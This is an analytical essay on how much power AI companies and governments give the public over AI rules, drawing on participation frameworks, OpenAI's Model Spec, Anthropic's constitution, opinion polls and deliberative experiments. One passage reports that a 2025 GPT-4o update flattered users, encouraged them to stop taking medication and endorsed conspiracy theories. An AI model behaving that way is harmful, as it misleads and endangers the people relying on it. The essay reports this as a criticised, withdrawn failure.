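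*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical papers. Research on these practices typically uses interviews, surveys and workshops, so it depends on what practitioners are willing to report. Companies' published rules are a separate source of evidence, but judging them requires a way to measure how much power a company has given up.

### Two scales of power

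The best-known scale is the ladder of citizen participation, which Sherry Arnstein devised for city planning in 1969. It has eight rungs:

1. Manipulation
2. Therapy
3. Informing
4. Consultation
5. Placation
6. Partnership
7. Delegated power
8. Citizen control

On the lowest two rungs of Arnstein's ladder, officials use meetings to win people over or to correct their attitudes, which Arnstein did not count as participation. On the next three, from informing to placation, officials tell people about a plan, ask for their opinions or give a few of them seats on a committee, but still make the decision, which Arnstein called tokenism. On the top three, from partnership upwards, people can negotiate with officials or decide for themselves.

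Groves and colleagues used this ladder to sort the methods their interviewees had named. They put citizens' juries and audits under citizen power, user testing and consultation under tokenism, and surveys under non-participation. But sorting by method can mislead. A citizens' jury has no power if the company may ignore its verdict, and survey respondents could have a great deal if the company promised beforehand to do what the majority wanted.

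The Democracy Levels framework avoids this problem by focusing on who makes the decision. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) define six levels and illustrate them with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. The framework applies to both companies and regulators. Under the framework, a process is democratic if participants are equals at some essential stage, as in an election or a citizens' assembly.

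| Level | What the democratic process does | Who makes the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company alone |
| L1 | Informs the company's decision | The company, after it has interpreted the public's recommendations |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision | The public, unless the company amends or vetoes the rules in a way it has fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Produces a binding decision | The public, as long as the rules are feasible |
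| L4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions and binds the company | The public, whenever such a condition arises |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | The public, through a system of checks and balances |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution at L1. They think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for merging, rewording, and accepting or rejecting the public's principles. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but only L1 when it advises on policy. The board wasn't designed to represent the public, so the L4 rating means only that Meta gave up some power, which didn't necessarily go to the public.

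Giving more power to a poor process could commit a company to a bad decision, so Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of a process, including whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. The levels also don't account for how important a question is, so a binding vote on a chatbot's tone would rate higher than non-binding advice on whether to release a dangerous model.

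The framework does not prescribe a level for each decision. But Ovadya and colleagues think the case for giving up power is stronger when a decision affects third parties who cannot easily avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to make giving up power worthwhile. One of their examples is deciding which safety thresholds a highly capable model must meet before release.

### Participation washing, and the case for limited input

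A company can consult the public without giving up any control. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. They compare it with international development schemes in which powerful agencies manufactured the consent of local communities, and with planning workshops that cities require before approving a project. Experts may hold such a workshop and then ignore what people asked for.

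Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or correct mistakes in a map app participate as work, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. Consultation usually means a short project, after which the company carries on alone. Participation as justice requires a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that communities in such a partnership help decide whether anyone should build the model.

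Participation has not always given people more power. In the 1970s, Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Large American companies then adopted similar methods for office technology. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022), these methods improved the products but were very unlikely to empower the people who had helped.

Sloane and colleagues even doubt that companies can make genuinely just machine-learning products under present economic conditions. If they are right, better consultation can't solve the problem, and their objection is to commercial AI as a whole. Readers who don't share that doubt can still accept their narrower point that a company should not describe a workshop as a partnership.

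The usual reply is that limited input is better than none. Ovadya and colleagues come close to this when they recommend comparing organisations with the status quo or with their peers, rather than with an ideal. They argue that companies need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. A published scale also makes it easier to notice when a company exaggerates how democratic it is. Ovadya and colleagues have some interest in encouraging companies to begin, since several of them work for organisations that run or promote such exercises and two worked at Meta, but that does not make their argument wrong.

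*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) draws on interviews with teams that took part in OpenAI's project on democratic input. The paper does not blame a profit-making company for failing to solve the whole problem in a pilot, but it warns that such a prominent experiment may set precedents for what others consider possible or desirable. It suggests that participation in AI need not, or should not, happen through AI companies alone.

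Limited input can be better or worse than none, depending on how a company uses it. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people about a chatbot's medical answers and rewrites a warning that many of them misunderstood. Patients benefit, although none of them had any power over the company. But suppose the company then cites the exercise to persuade a legislature that it needs no outside regulator. If it succeeds, patients lose a regulator that could have overruled the company, and the clearer warning doesn't make up for that. Companies can reduce this danger by saying beforehand what participants may decide, and afterwards which requests they rejected and why.

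### Who controls OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Anyone at the company can comment on it or propose changes, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). Dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves each update. People outside the company can read the document, criticise it and send feedback, but they have no vote on the final text.

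OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises. An update in September 2025 included changes based on public input. *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and adopted some changes where respondents' views differed from the Model Spec.

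In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But OpenAI ran the survey itself and decided which changes to adopt, so the exercise was L1 at most and counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Routine feedback falls short of L1 because the people who send it are not equals at any stage of the decision.

Users have more control over their own conversations. The Model Spec lets users and developers change defaults, such as the model's tone, but not hard rules, which mainly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law, and attempts to undermine the order of priority among instructions. People outside OpenAI therefore have the least control over the rules that matter most to AI safety. This is partly unavoidable, since these rules have to apply to everyone. But because users cannot opt out of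 a hard rule, they have a stronger claim to be heard while OpenAI is writing it.

OpenAI argues that detailed rules give people something to debate, whereas a bare instruction to "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to decide what to refuse. But influencing the text of OpenAI's Model Spec does not necessarily change how the model behaves. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind the text or accidentally produce different behaviour. OpenAI has published tests to track these differences.

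### Who controls Anthropic's constitution

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published the current form of its constitution, a long explanation of the values it wants its Claude models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, and also credits three other named people, several Claude models and many other contributors. It acknowledges external reviewers too. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that two of the fifteen external contributors listed were Catholic clergy: a California pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

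Such advice may well improve the constitution. It fits an epistocratic approach better than a democratic one, because the reviewers have relevant expertise but no mandate from the people who use Claude or are affected by it. Being listed as a reviewer also doesn't imply that someone agreed with the final text or could have blocked it.

Anthropic released the constitution under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. Another company could therefore adopt an amended version, but the licence gives outsiders no say over the version Anthropic uses to train Claude. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, how much the constitution matters will depend partly on the role of outside actors in shaping it.

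The two companies also write for different readers. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. The constitution's main audience is Claude itself, as the legal scholar Yuval Shany and three co-authors explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. They say it aims to instill the values Anthropic wants Claude to follow, partly by discussing the reasons for them. Critics can dispute those reasons, but definite rules would make it easier to tell when a model has broken one.

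Neither document gives outsiders a way to refuse a new version. A company could add a court-like review body, but Abiri argues that the public would still not have written the rules. Both documents also deal mainly with how a model behaves. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few decision-makers typically control earlier choices too, such as how to collect training data.

### Objecting after release

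People who had no say in a model's rules may still be able to object to its behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version encouraged users to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

That worked because the problem was widespread and the examples were often funny or alarming enough to share. A fault that affects a small group in a less striking way might never attract attention. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a more systematic method, which has three steps:

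1. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences that they think were harmful.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns.
3. If the reports meet certain conditions, the administrator acts on them.

The United States already has such a system for vaccines. Patients report the vaccine, the suspected side effect and some personal details. If they report a side effect more often than normal, health authorities investigate. Reports about COVID-19 vaccines showed such an increase for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle.

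Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they seldom reveal a pattern in any one system. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws usually deal with each flaw separately.

The reports can be hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of all applicants for a bank's loans report unfair treatment, but 6% of Black applicants do. The bank's model may discriminate against Black applicants, or they may report discrimination more readily because they have better reason to suspect it. An administrator would need data on the loan decisions to tell which, and the bank might not want to provide it.

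The possible responses to reports therefore depend on who collects them. A company that collects reports about its own model can withdraw the model quickly, but it can also ignore the reports. A hospital that collects its doctors' reports about a note-taking tool can warn the doctors and press the supplier to fix the tool. A charity can publicise a pattern in the reports or gather evidence for a lawsuit, and a regulator can order a change if the law gives it that power.

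People can report harm from an AI system, but whether their reports work like a refusal depends on how the administrator responds. If a company promised to withdraw an update once reports of a certain harm passed a fixed threshold, users could collectively stop the update. Without such a promise, their reports only give the company information. Reporting also depends on people knowing that an AI system has affected them, which a rejected tenant or job applicant may not know. Reports made after release would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

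### Renamed institutes and the European code

Unlike users and reviewers, governments can compel companies. In 2025, two governments changed the stated purpose of their AI safety bodies by ministerial decision. In February, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main government contact for testing AI systems and presented the change as a move away from censorship and regulation.

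Neither change required a public vote, and in both cases the institute was part of the minister's own department. Kyle's letter to a parliamentary committee let Parliament question his decision but gave it no power to stop him. Both ministers served elected governments, so they had a better claim than any company to set public priorities. But a general election covers so many issues that its result is weak evidence of whether voters want a safety institute to study bias.

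The European Union involved many more people in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which for the most capable models include assessing and reducing severe risks. Article 56 of the Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to invite companies that make general-purpose models to take part in drafting, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and by the Commission's count more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed before it published the final text in July 2025.

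These contributors could propose changes, but the independent experts decided what to write. Each model company could also decline to sign. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A patients' group that thought that chapter too weak had no equivalent way to reject it.

A company that rejects the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the Act, so the code has a link to public authority that the Model Spec and the constitution lack.

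### The White House accord and the workers' letter

No such law backs the voluntary accord that Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

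The only signatories were the president and the companies whose conduct the accord concerns. Any company could have declined to sign, and one that signed can legally break its promises. For everyone else, the most promising part of the accord is the external auditor. How much the auditor protects them will depend on who chooses it, whether its findings become public, and whether a bad finding can delay a release.

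AI workers had made their own demand in July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which, as its title indicates, concerned how fast companies develop the most advanced systems. Employees have power that the public lacks, because they can refuse to do the work and experienced researchers are hard to replace. But a letter alone does not oblige an employer to act. The interviews by Groves and by Kallina also suggest that staff who want their companies to listen to outsiders often fail to persuade their managers.

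AI workers also can't speak for everyone their products affect. They understand the technology better than most people, but their pay and careers depend on it. Other people might want development to go faster than these workers do, or even slower. If companies did slow down, those people would have more time to influence the decision, but they would still need a way to do so.

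## What surveys and citizens' panels show about public wishes

Surveys and citizens' panels are two ways to find out what people outside companies and governments want from AI. In a survey, a sample of people answer questions, usually within minutes and without preparation, while a citizens' panel gives a smaller group information and time to discuss it first. Both methods can show what people accept, but not whether they have good reason to accept it.

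### Whether people want AI to slow down

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans.

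The Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 US adults a similar question in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. By September, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Most US adults therefore seem to have thought AI was moving too fast before the most recent warnings.

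Most respondents to a Gallup survey said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% chose this priority, 9% preferred developing capabilities as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, Gallup ran the survey in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition between countries.

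In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this conflict more directly. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. But neither trade-off mentioned the possible benefits of faster development, such as finding a treatment for a disease sooner, which might have changed some respondents' answers.

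Americans are also unusually worried. In June 2025, half of US adults told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That share was 37% in 2021 and has risen to 52% since the June 2025 survey, according to TechSpot (2026). *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited. People in both countries use many of the same AI models, so an American majority for slowing down does not represent everyone affected. The lower concern in South Korea also does not mean that people there have agreed to the present pace.

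### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for slowing AI down depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the results of three questions, each offering two of the same three policies.

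| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Supporters of a ban could truthfully say that 63% of voters chose one, and opponents that only 21% did. The three results together are more informative than either figure because they show that mandatory standards beat both alternatives, so the majorities do not form a cycle.

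In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. That proposal closely resembles the temporary ban on more powerful systems, which only 21% preferred to mandatory standards. The two are not identical, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But much of the gap probably comes from the form of the question. The 82% were responding to a statement with no competing option, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

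Questions about data centres, which house the computers that run AI, had a similar result. When voters were asked to choose between a local data centre with no rules specific to AI and no data centre, 57% preferred no data centre. This fell to 38% when the data centre came with safety requirements and job protections. People who object to a data centre may therefore be objecting partly to the terms on which a company would run it.

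The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, which makes its overall percentages less reliable than those from randomly recruited panels. Its results by age are also a reason for caution, because it found that older people were much more worried, whereas Pew and a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found more pessimism among the young. Ipsos conducted the ABC/*Post* poll in October 2026 on a randomly recruited panel of 2,545 US adults. The Pulse of NH published ABC's report as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

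| Survey | Answer | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | AI will affect society negatively over 20 years | 48% (18–29) | 37% (50 and over) |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) |
| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65 and over) |

The surveys asked different questions, and someone can be excited about a technology and still expect it to do harm. But Gallup (2026) also found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The young people in the AI Policy Institute's sample may have been unusual. Comparisons between the institute's own questions are safer, because the same people answered all of them.

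### Which harms people put first

Respondents to the Ipsos poll rated how great a risk various consequences of AI's growth posed. The share who called each one a "high risk" varied widely.

| Possible consequence | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
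| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction came last in the Ipsos results, though a third of adults called it a high risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk also came last among people's concerns about AI, in every demographic group. Critics of research on existential risk could point to these rankings, but the Ipsos question measures how people judge a risk, not what they want done about it. A person who thinks extinction unlikely may still want the government to make preventing it a priority, much as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

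In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

The concerns people report in these polls don't match those of either the safety camp or the ethics camp alone. Hacking, the most common fear, and human control both belong mostly to the safety camp, while inequality is closer to the ethics camp's concerns. Jobs come near the top in both polls but are neither camp's main subject. The published results of the Ipsos poll include no question about discrimination, so we can't tell from them where people would rank it.

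Opinion on the two camps' concerns also divides by party. In the Ipsos poll, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Democrats were more worried about both, which is some evidence against the idea that concern about one displaces concern about the other.

Transformer's article describes a disagreement about what AI safety campaigners should do with such findings. Alex McCoy, who works for the political group Humans First, argues that campaigners need allies who care about jobs, surveillance and children to gain the power to oppose the companies. He says that when people worry mainly about present problems, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would try to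 address everyone's concerns and drop extinction. The polls support McCoy's view that many people hold both kinds of concern, but they can't show whether a law written by a broad coalition would still deal with extinction, which is Leicht's worry.

### What national averages hide

People regard different uses of AI very differently, so the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about eight uses separately for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). In October and November 2024, they surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited responded. 86% of respondents thought AI was beneficial for assessing cancer risk from a scan, compared with 36% for mental health chatbots.

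Many people saw benefits and dangers in the same use. For cancer scans, 64% worried that professionals would rely on the technology instead of their own judgement. Police use of facial recognition had the most support, with 91% calling it beneficial, but 54% worried about false accusations.

The two institutes deliberately included more people from groups that surveys often miss. The sample contained 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with few digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. Interviewers telephoned 222 participants who did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

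| Concern | Whole public | Black people | Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of facial recognition | 39% | 57% | 52% |
| False accusations from that use | 54% | 66% | 62% |

In a national vote, the public might well approve a police facial recognition system that worries most Black and Asian people. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites evidence that the technology disproportionately harms people of colour, so they also have more reason to worry. A national majority would therefore be poor evidence that the people most at risk had accepted the system.

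The figures for Black respondents are less precise than the others. With 198 people, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, even before allowing for weighting. Chance can't easily explain the 18-point gap on facial recognition, but the 12-point gap on false accusations is less certain. The institutes wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but the panel had only 353 Black members, and they invited all of them. The "Asian" category also combines Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese communities, whose views may differ.

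Income and digital skills made a smaller difference. Among the whole public, 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affected their lives, compared with 68% of people on low incomes and 69% of those with few digital skills. People on low incomes also saw less benefit in AI relative to their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for other characteristics such as age.

People may not know that AI is involved in decisions about them. Only 18% of the public had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, whereas 93% had heard of driverless cars. Surveys can still describe the welfare AI to people and record their reactions, but few of them will have had an earlier chance to object to it.

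### Whom people trust to set the rules

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but many doubt that their government can do it well. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

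These answers are compatible, since people can want a better regulator than they expect to get. They also depend partly on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. But a change of government would not satisfy everyone, because 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll and 49% in the Ipsos poll trusted neither party to handle AI.

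Survey results on who should write the rules for AI depend on whether people may choose more than one answer. In Gallup's survey, 54% said the government should create rules for AI companies and 53% said the companies should work together on a shared set, so some people must have chosen both. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between government-led and company-led standards, 62% chose government and 24% chose companies. The second survey suggests that few people want industry to lead, although a lobbyist could quote the first as evidence that the public wants industry to write the rules.

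In the British survey, which also allowed several answers, the two institutes asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely. Of those surveyed, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI. People under 45 tended to prefer the companies, and people over 55 tended to prefer a regulator. Choosing the companies does not necessarily mean trusting them to police themselves, and 88% of respondents said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

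People agree more on who should check the companies' work. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the company itself. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults in June 2026, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The same share wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk.

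Public support for a regulator does not necessarily lead to one. In a further poll, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2025, 89% of the British public supported an independent AI regulator (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, notes that the technology minister had effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill the day before. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, contrasts this with the governing Labour Party's election promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. Parker works for the institute that ran the poll and supports stricter rules, but the promise and the absence of a bill are on the public record.

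Many British people are also wary of the state using AI. The polling company Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI dangerous and did not want public services to use it. Governments therefore can't assume that people who want them to restrain companies also trust them to use AI themselves.

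### Why a majority for safety is not consent to a programme

In Gallup's poll, 80% of respondents supported maintaining rules, but as Vigers and Lall acknowledge, the poll did not cover which rules they wanted. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, its most popular proposal, but it did not explain in its question how the switch would work.

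The institute describes three possibilities. A government could control access to the specialised chips that powerful systems need, for example through licences. A company could restrict or withdraw a model that people already use. The operator of a data centre could cut off the centre's power or network connection. These measures would burden different people. Licences might make it harder for a university to buy chips, and withdrawing a model could disrupt a hospital that relied on it.

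Nearly everyone can support an aim while a majority opposes each way of achieving it. Suppose 86 people in 100 want an off switch, but 30 of them would accept only chip licences, 30 only the withdrawal of models and 26 only the physical shutdown of data centres. Whichever method the government chose, at least 70 people would oppose it or would not want an off switch at all.

Even a survey that described one method in detail would not amount to consent. Respondents give an opinion without agreeing to be bound by it, and they can't withdraw it when the programme changes. A majority also can't consent on behalf of the minority. In a democracy, a legislature may impose a rule on people who disagree with it, because those people could vote, organise against the rule and replace the members who passed it. Answering a company's survey gives people none of these powers over the company.

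A government can also neglect what people asked for when it chooses a programme. In the AP-NORC poll, human control of AI and the protection of workers had about equal support. If a government cited that poll to justify a programme that spent all its money on research into controlling advanced AI, many respondents could reasonably object that it had ignored their jobs.

Surveys are more useful for testing claims about what the public wants. Peter Kyle, for example, appealed to public expectations when he renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute and ruled out a focus on bias. A few months earlier, the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey had found that 50% of people were worried about biased content from language models and 47% about harmful content. This gives little support to the idea that the public cared less about bias, although respondents did not say which body should deal with it.

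In the survey, half of respondents said that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% said that they did. Among people aged 65 to 74, 57% felt unrepresented. This is fairly direct evidence that many people do not accept how others make these decisions, whatever they think of the results.

### When people discuss before they answer

Some weaknesses of surveys come from asking people about systems they have never thought about. Deliberative forums are meant to correct this. Organisers choose a group that resembles the wider population, give participants briefing material, let them question experts and have them discuss the subject in small groups. If participants answer the same questions before and after, researchers can see how their opinions changed. A control group that answers both times without taking part helps researchers separate the effect of the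 discussion from that of the news.

Companies have used this method too. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, majorities accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers and could behave in a humanlike way, as long as users knew.

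These answers are more considered than most survey responses, and the condition that users must know is more useful to a designer than a simple yes or no. But Meta sponsored the forum and remained free to decide what to do with the results. Participants also discussed how chatbots should behave, which is a narrower question than whether a company should release a powerful model or what risks it may take with other people's safety.

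Governments can hold such panels too late to change the main decision. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 people, chosen by lot, to discuss AI over three weekends and produce messages for European policymakers. Negotiators had already reached political agreement on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel had little chance of changing the Act's main terms, though it could still influence how governments applied the Act or what they did next.

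Organisers also influence much of what participants learn. A briefing that begins with medical benefits may lead to different conclusions from one that begins with job losses, even if both are accurate. Letting people from opposing sides review the material reduces this risk, though someone still has to choose the reviewers. A change of opinion after discussion may come from better information, from the organisers' choice of material, or from a wish to agree with the group.

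The more common doubt is whether anyone acts on the results. In a 2023 review of evidence on public participation, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported some hesitation about whether officials and governments were able or willing to take the outcomes seriously or use them in policy. It also noted that the guests at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November would be governments, leading AI companies and researchers. The institute holds that decisions about AI cannot be legitimate without the views and experiences of those most affected. A well-run panel can supply some of those views, but governments can ignore panels as easily as polls.

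### The consultation behind the AI Bill of Rights

When preparing its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), the White House invited anyone to contact officials, rather than selecting a representative group. Alondra Nelson, who led the work at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, described it in the interview with Caroline Green. The office was trying to make science policy during a pandemic, when trust was low, and knew of viral videos showing that facial recognition worked differently for different communities.

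The consultation lasted about a year. It began with an article in *Wired* magazine by Nelson and a colleague, which asked Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and gave a White House email address. As Nelson and Green discuss, the team received fewer emails than it had expected. Nelson suspected that the White House's spam filter had blocked many others. The low number is therefore weak evidence of public indifference, especially since people had to see the article to learn of the address.

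Besides using email, Nelson's team drew on online discussions of particular subjects, such as privacy and health care, led by civil society groups. Every member of the team also kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked. Many of these people came from industry and universities, but the team also met rabbis and high school students. After nearly a year of these meetings, it had a draft.

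Nelson's team wrote the Blueprint in plain language and addressed it to the public. Its principles include safe and effective systems and some control over personal data. The Blueprint also says people should know when AI has contributed to an important decision about them, such as one on a mortgage or a job, and should have some recourse if they disagree with the result. Nelson acknowledged that others in AI policy had already said all of this, but thought it mattered that the White House was now saying it. Because the ideas were not new, it is hard to tell how much the consultation changed the content.

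An open invitation reaches people that a survey would miss, and a conversation with a student can reveal a problem that no pollster thought to ask about. But it favours people who follow technology news, have free time on weekdays or belong to an organisation, and it cannot show how common a view is. Nelson said that many people stay out of such discussions because they have been told that AI is too complex for them to understand. Giving them an email address does little to change that belief, though her team's meetings with people outside the field may have done more.

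Participants in the consultation had no vote on the text, and officials decided what to include. The Blueprint was not binding, so people could not enforce any of the protections it described. The next administration had, in Nelson's words, "a new kind of vision for AI". Teachers still use the document in school curricula, and it is the subject of a Harvard Business School case study.

Nelson calls the Blueprint "civic infrastructure", meaning that a patient who cannot get past an automated system to reach her doctor can learn from it that she is right to expect something better. The British survey suggests many people would share that expectation, since 65% said a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology. The Blueprint can help her explain why she should be able to appeal, but someone else has to provide the appeals procedure.

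## Experiments that wrote public input into models

After a survey or a citizens' panel, someone at a company still has to turn the results into rules for a model. In several experiments since 2023, researchers have tried to make that step more direct by building rules from what members of the public said. In one experiment, they trained a model on those rules. The researchers published much of their process, so outsiders can check how much of the rules came from the public and how much came from the people running the experiments.

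### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe the experiment produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. They kept Anthropic's constitutional AI method and changed only the list of principles.

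Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. In total, 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but these figures imply about 38. They also sort participants into groups of 708 and 386, which makes 1,094 people. They explain neither difference.)

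Participants voted on rules for the chatbot, but the researchers designed the process and decided whom to ask. A survey company recruited a sample that resembled US adults in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not balance it by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trial runs without this filter had attracted spam. They assumed the filter would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

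The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and seven of these were inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They thought the seed statements were unlikely to have made much difference, because participants voted on 275 statements in total. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with participants' own statements, so about one in eight of its principles came at least partly from the researchers. Participants might have suggested the same ideas anyway, since some, such as that a chatbot should not endorse torture, are widely shared.

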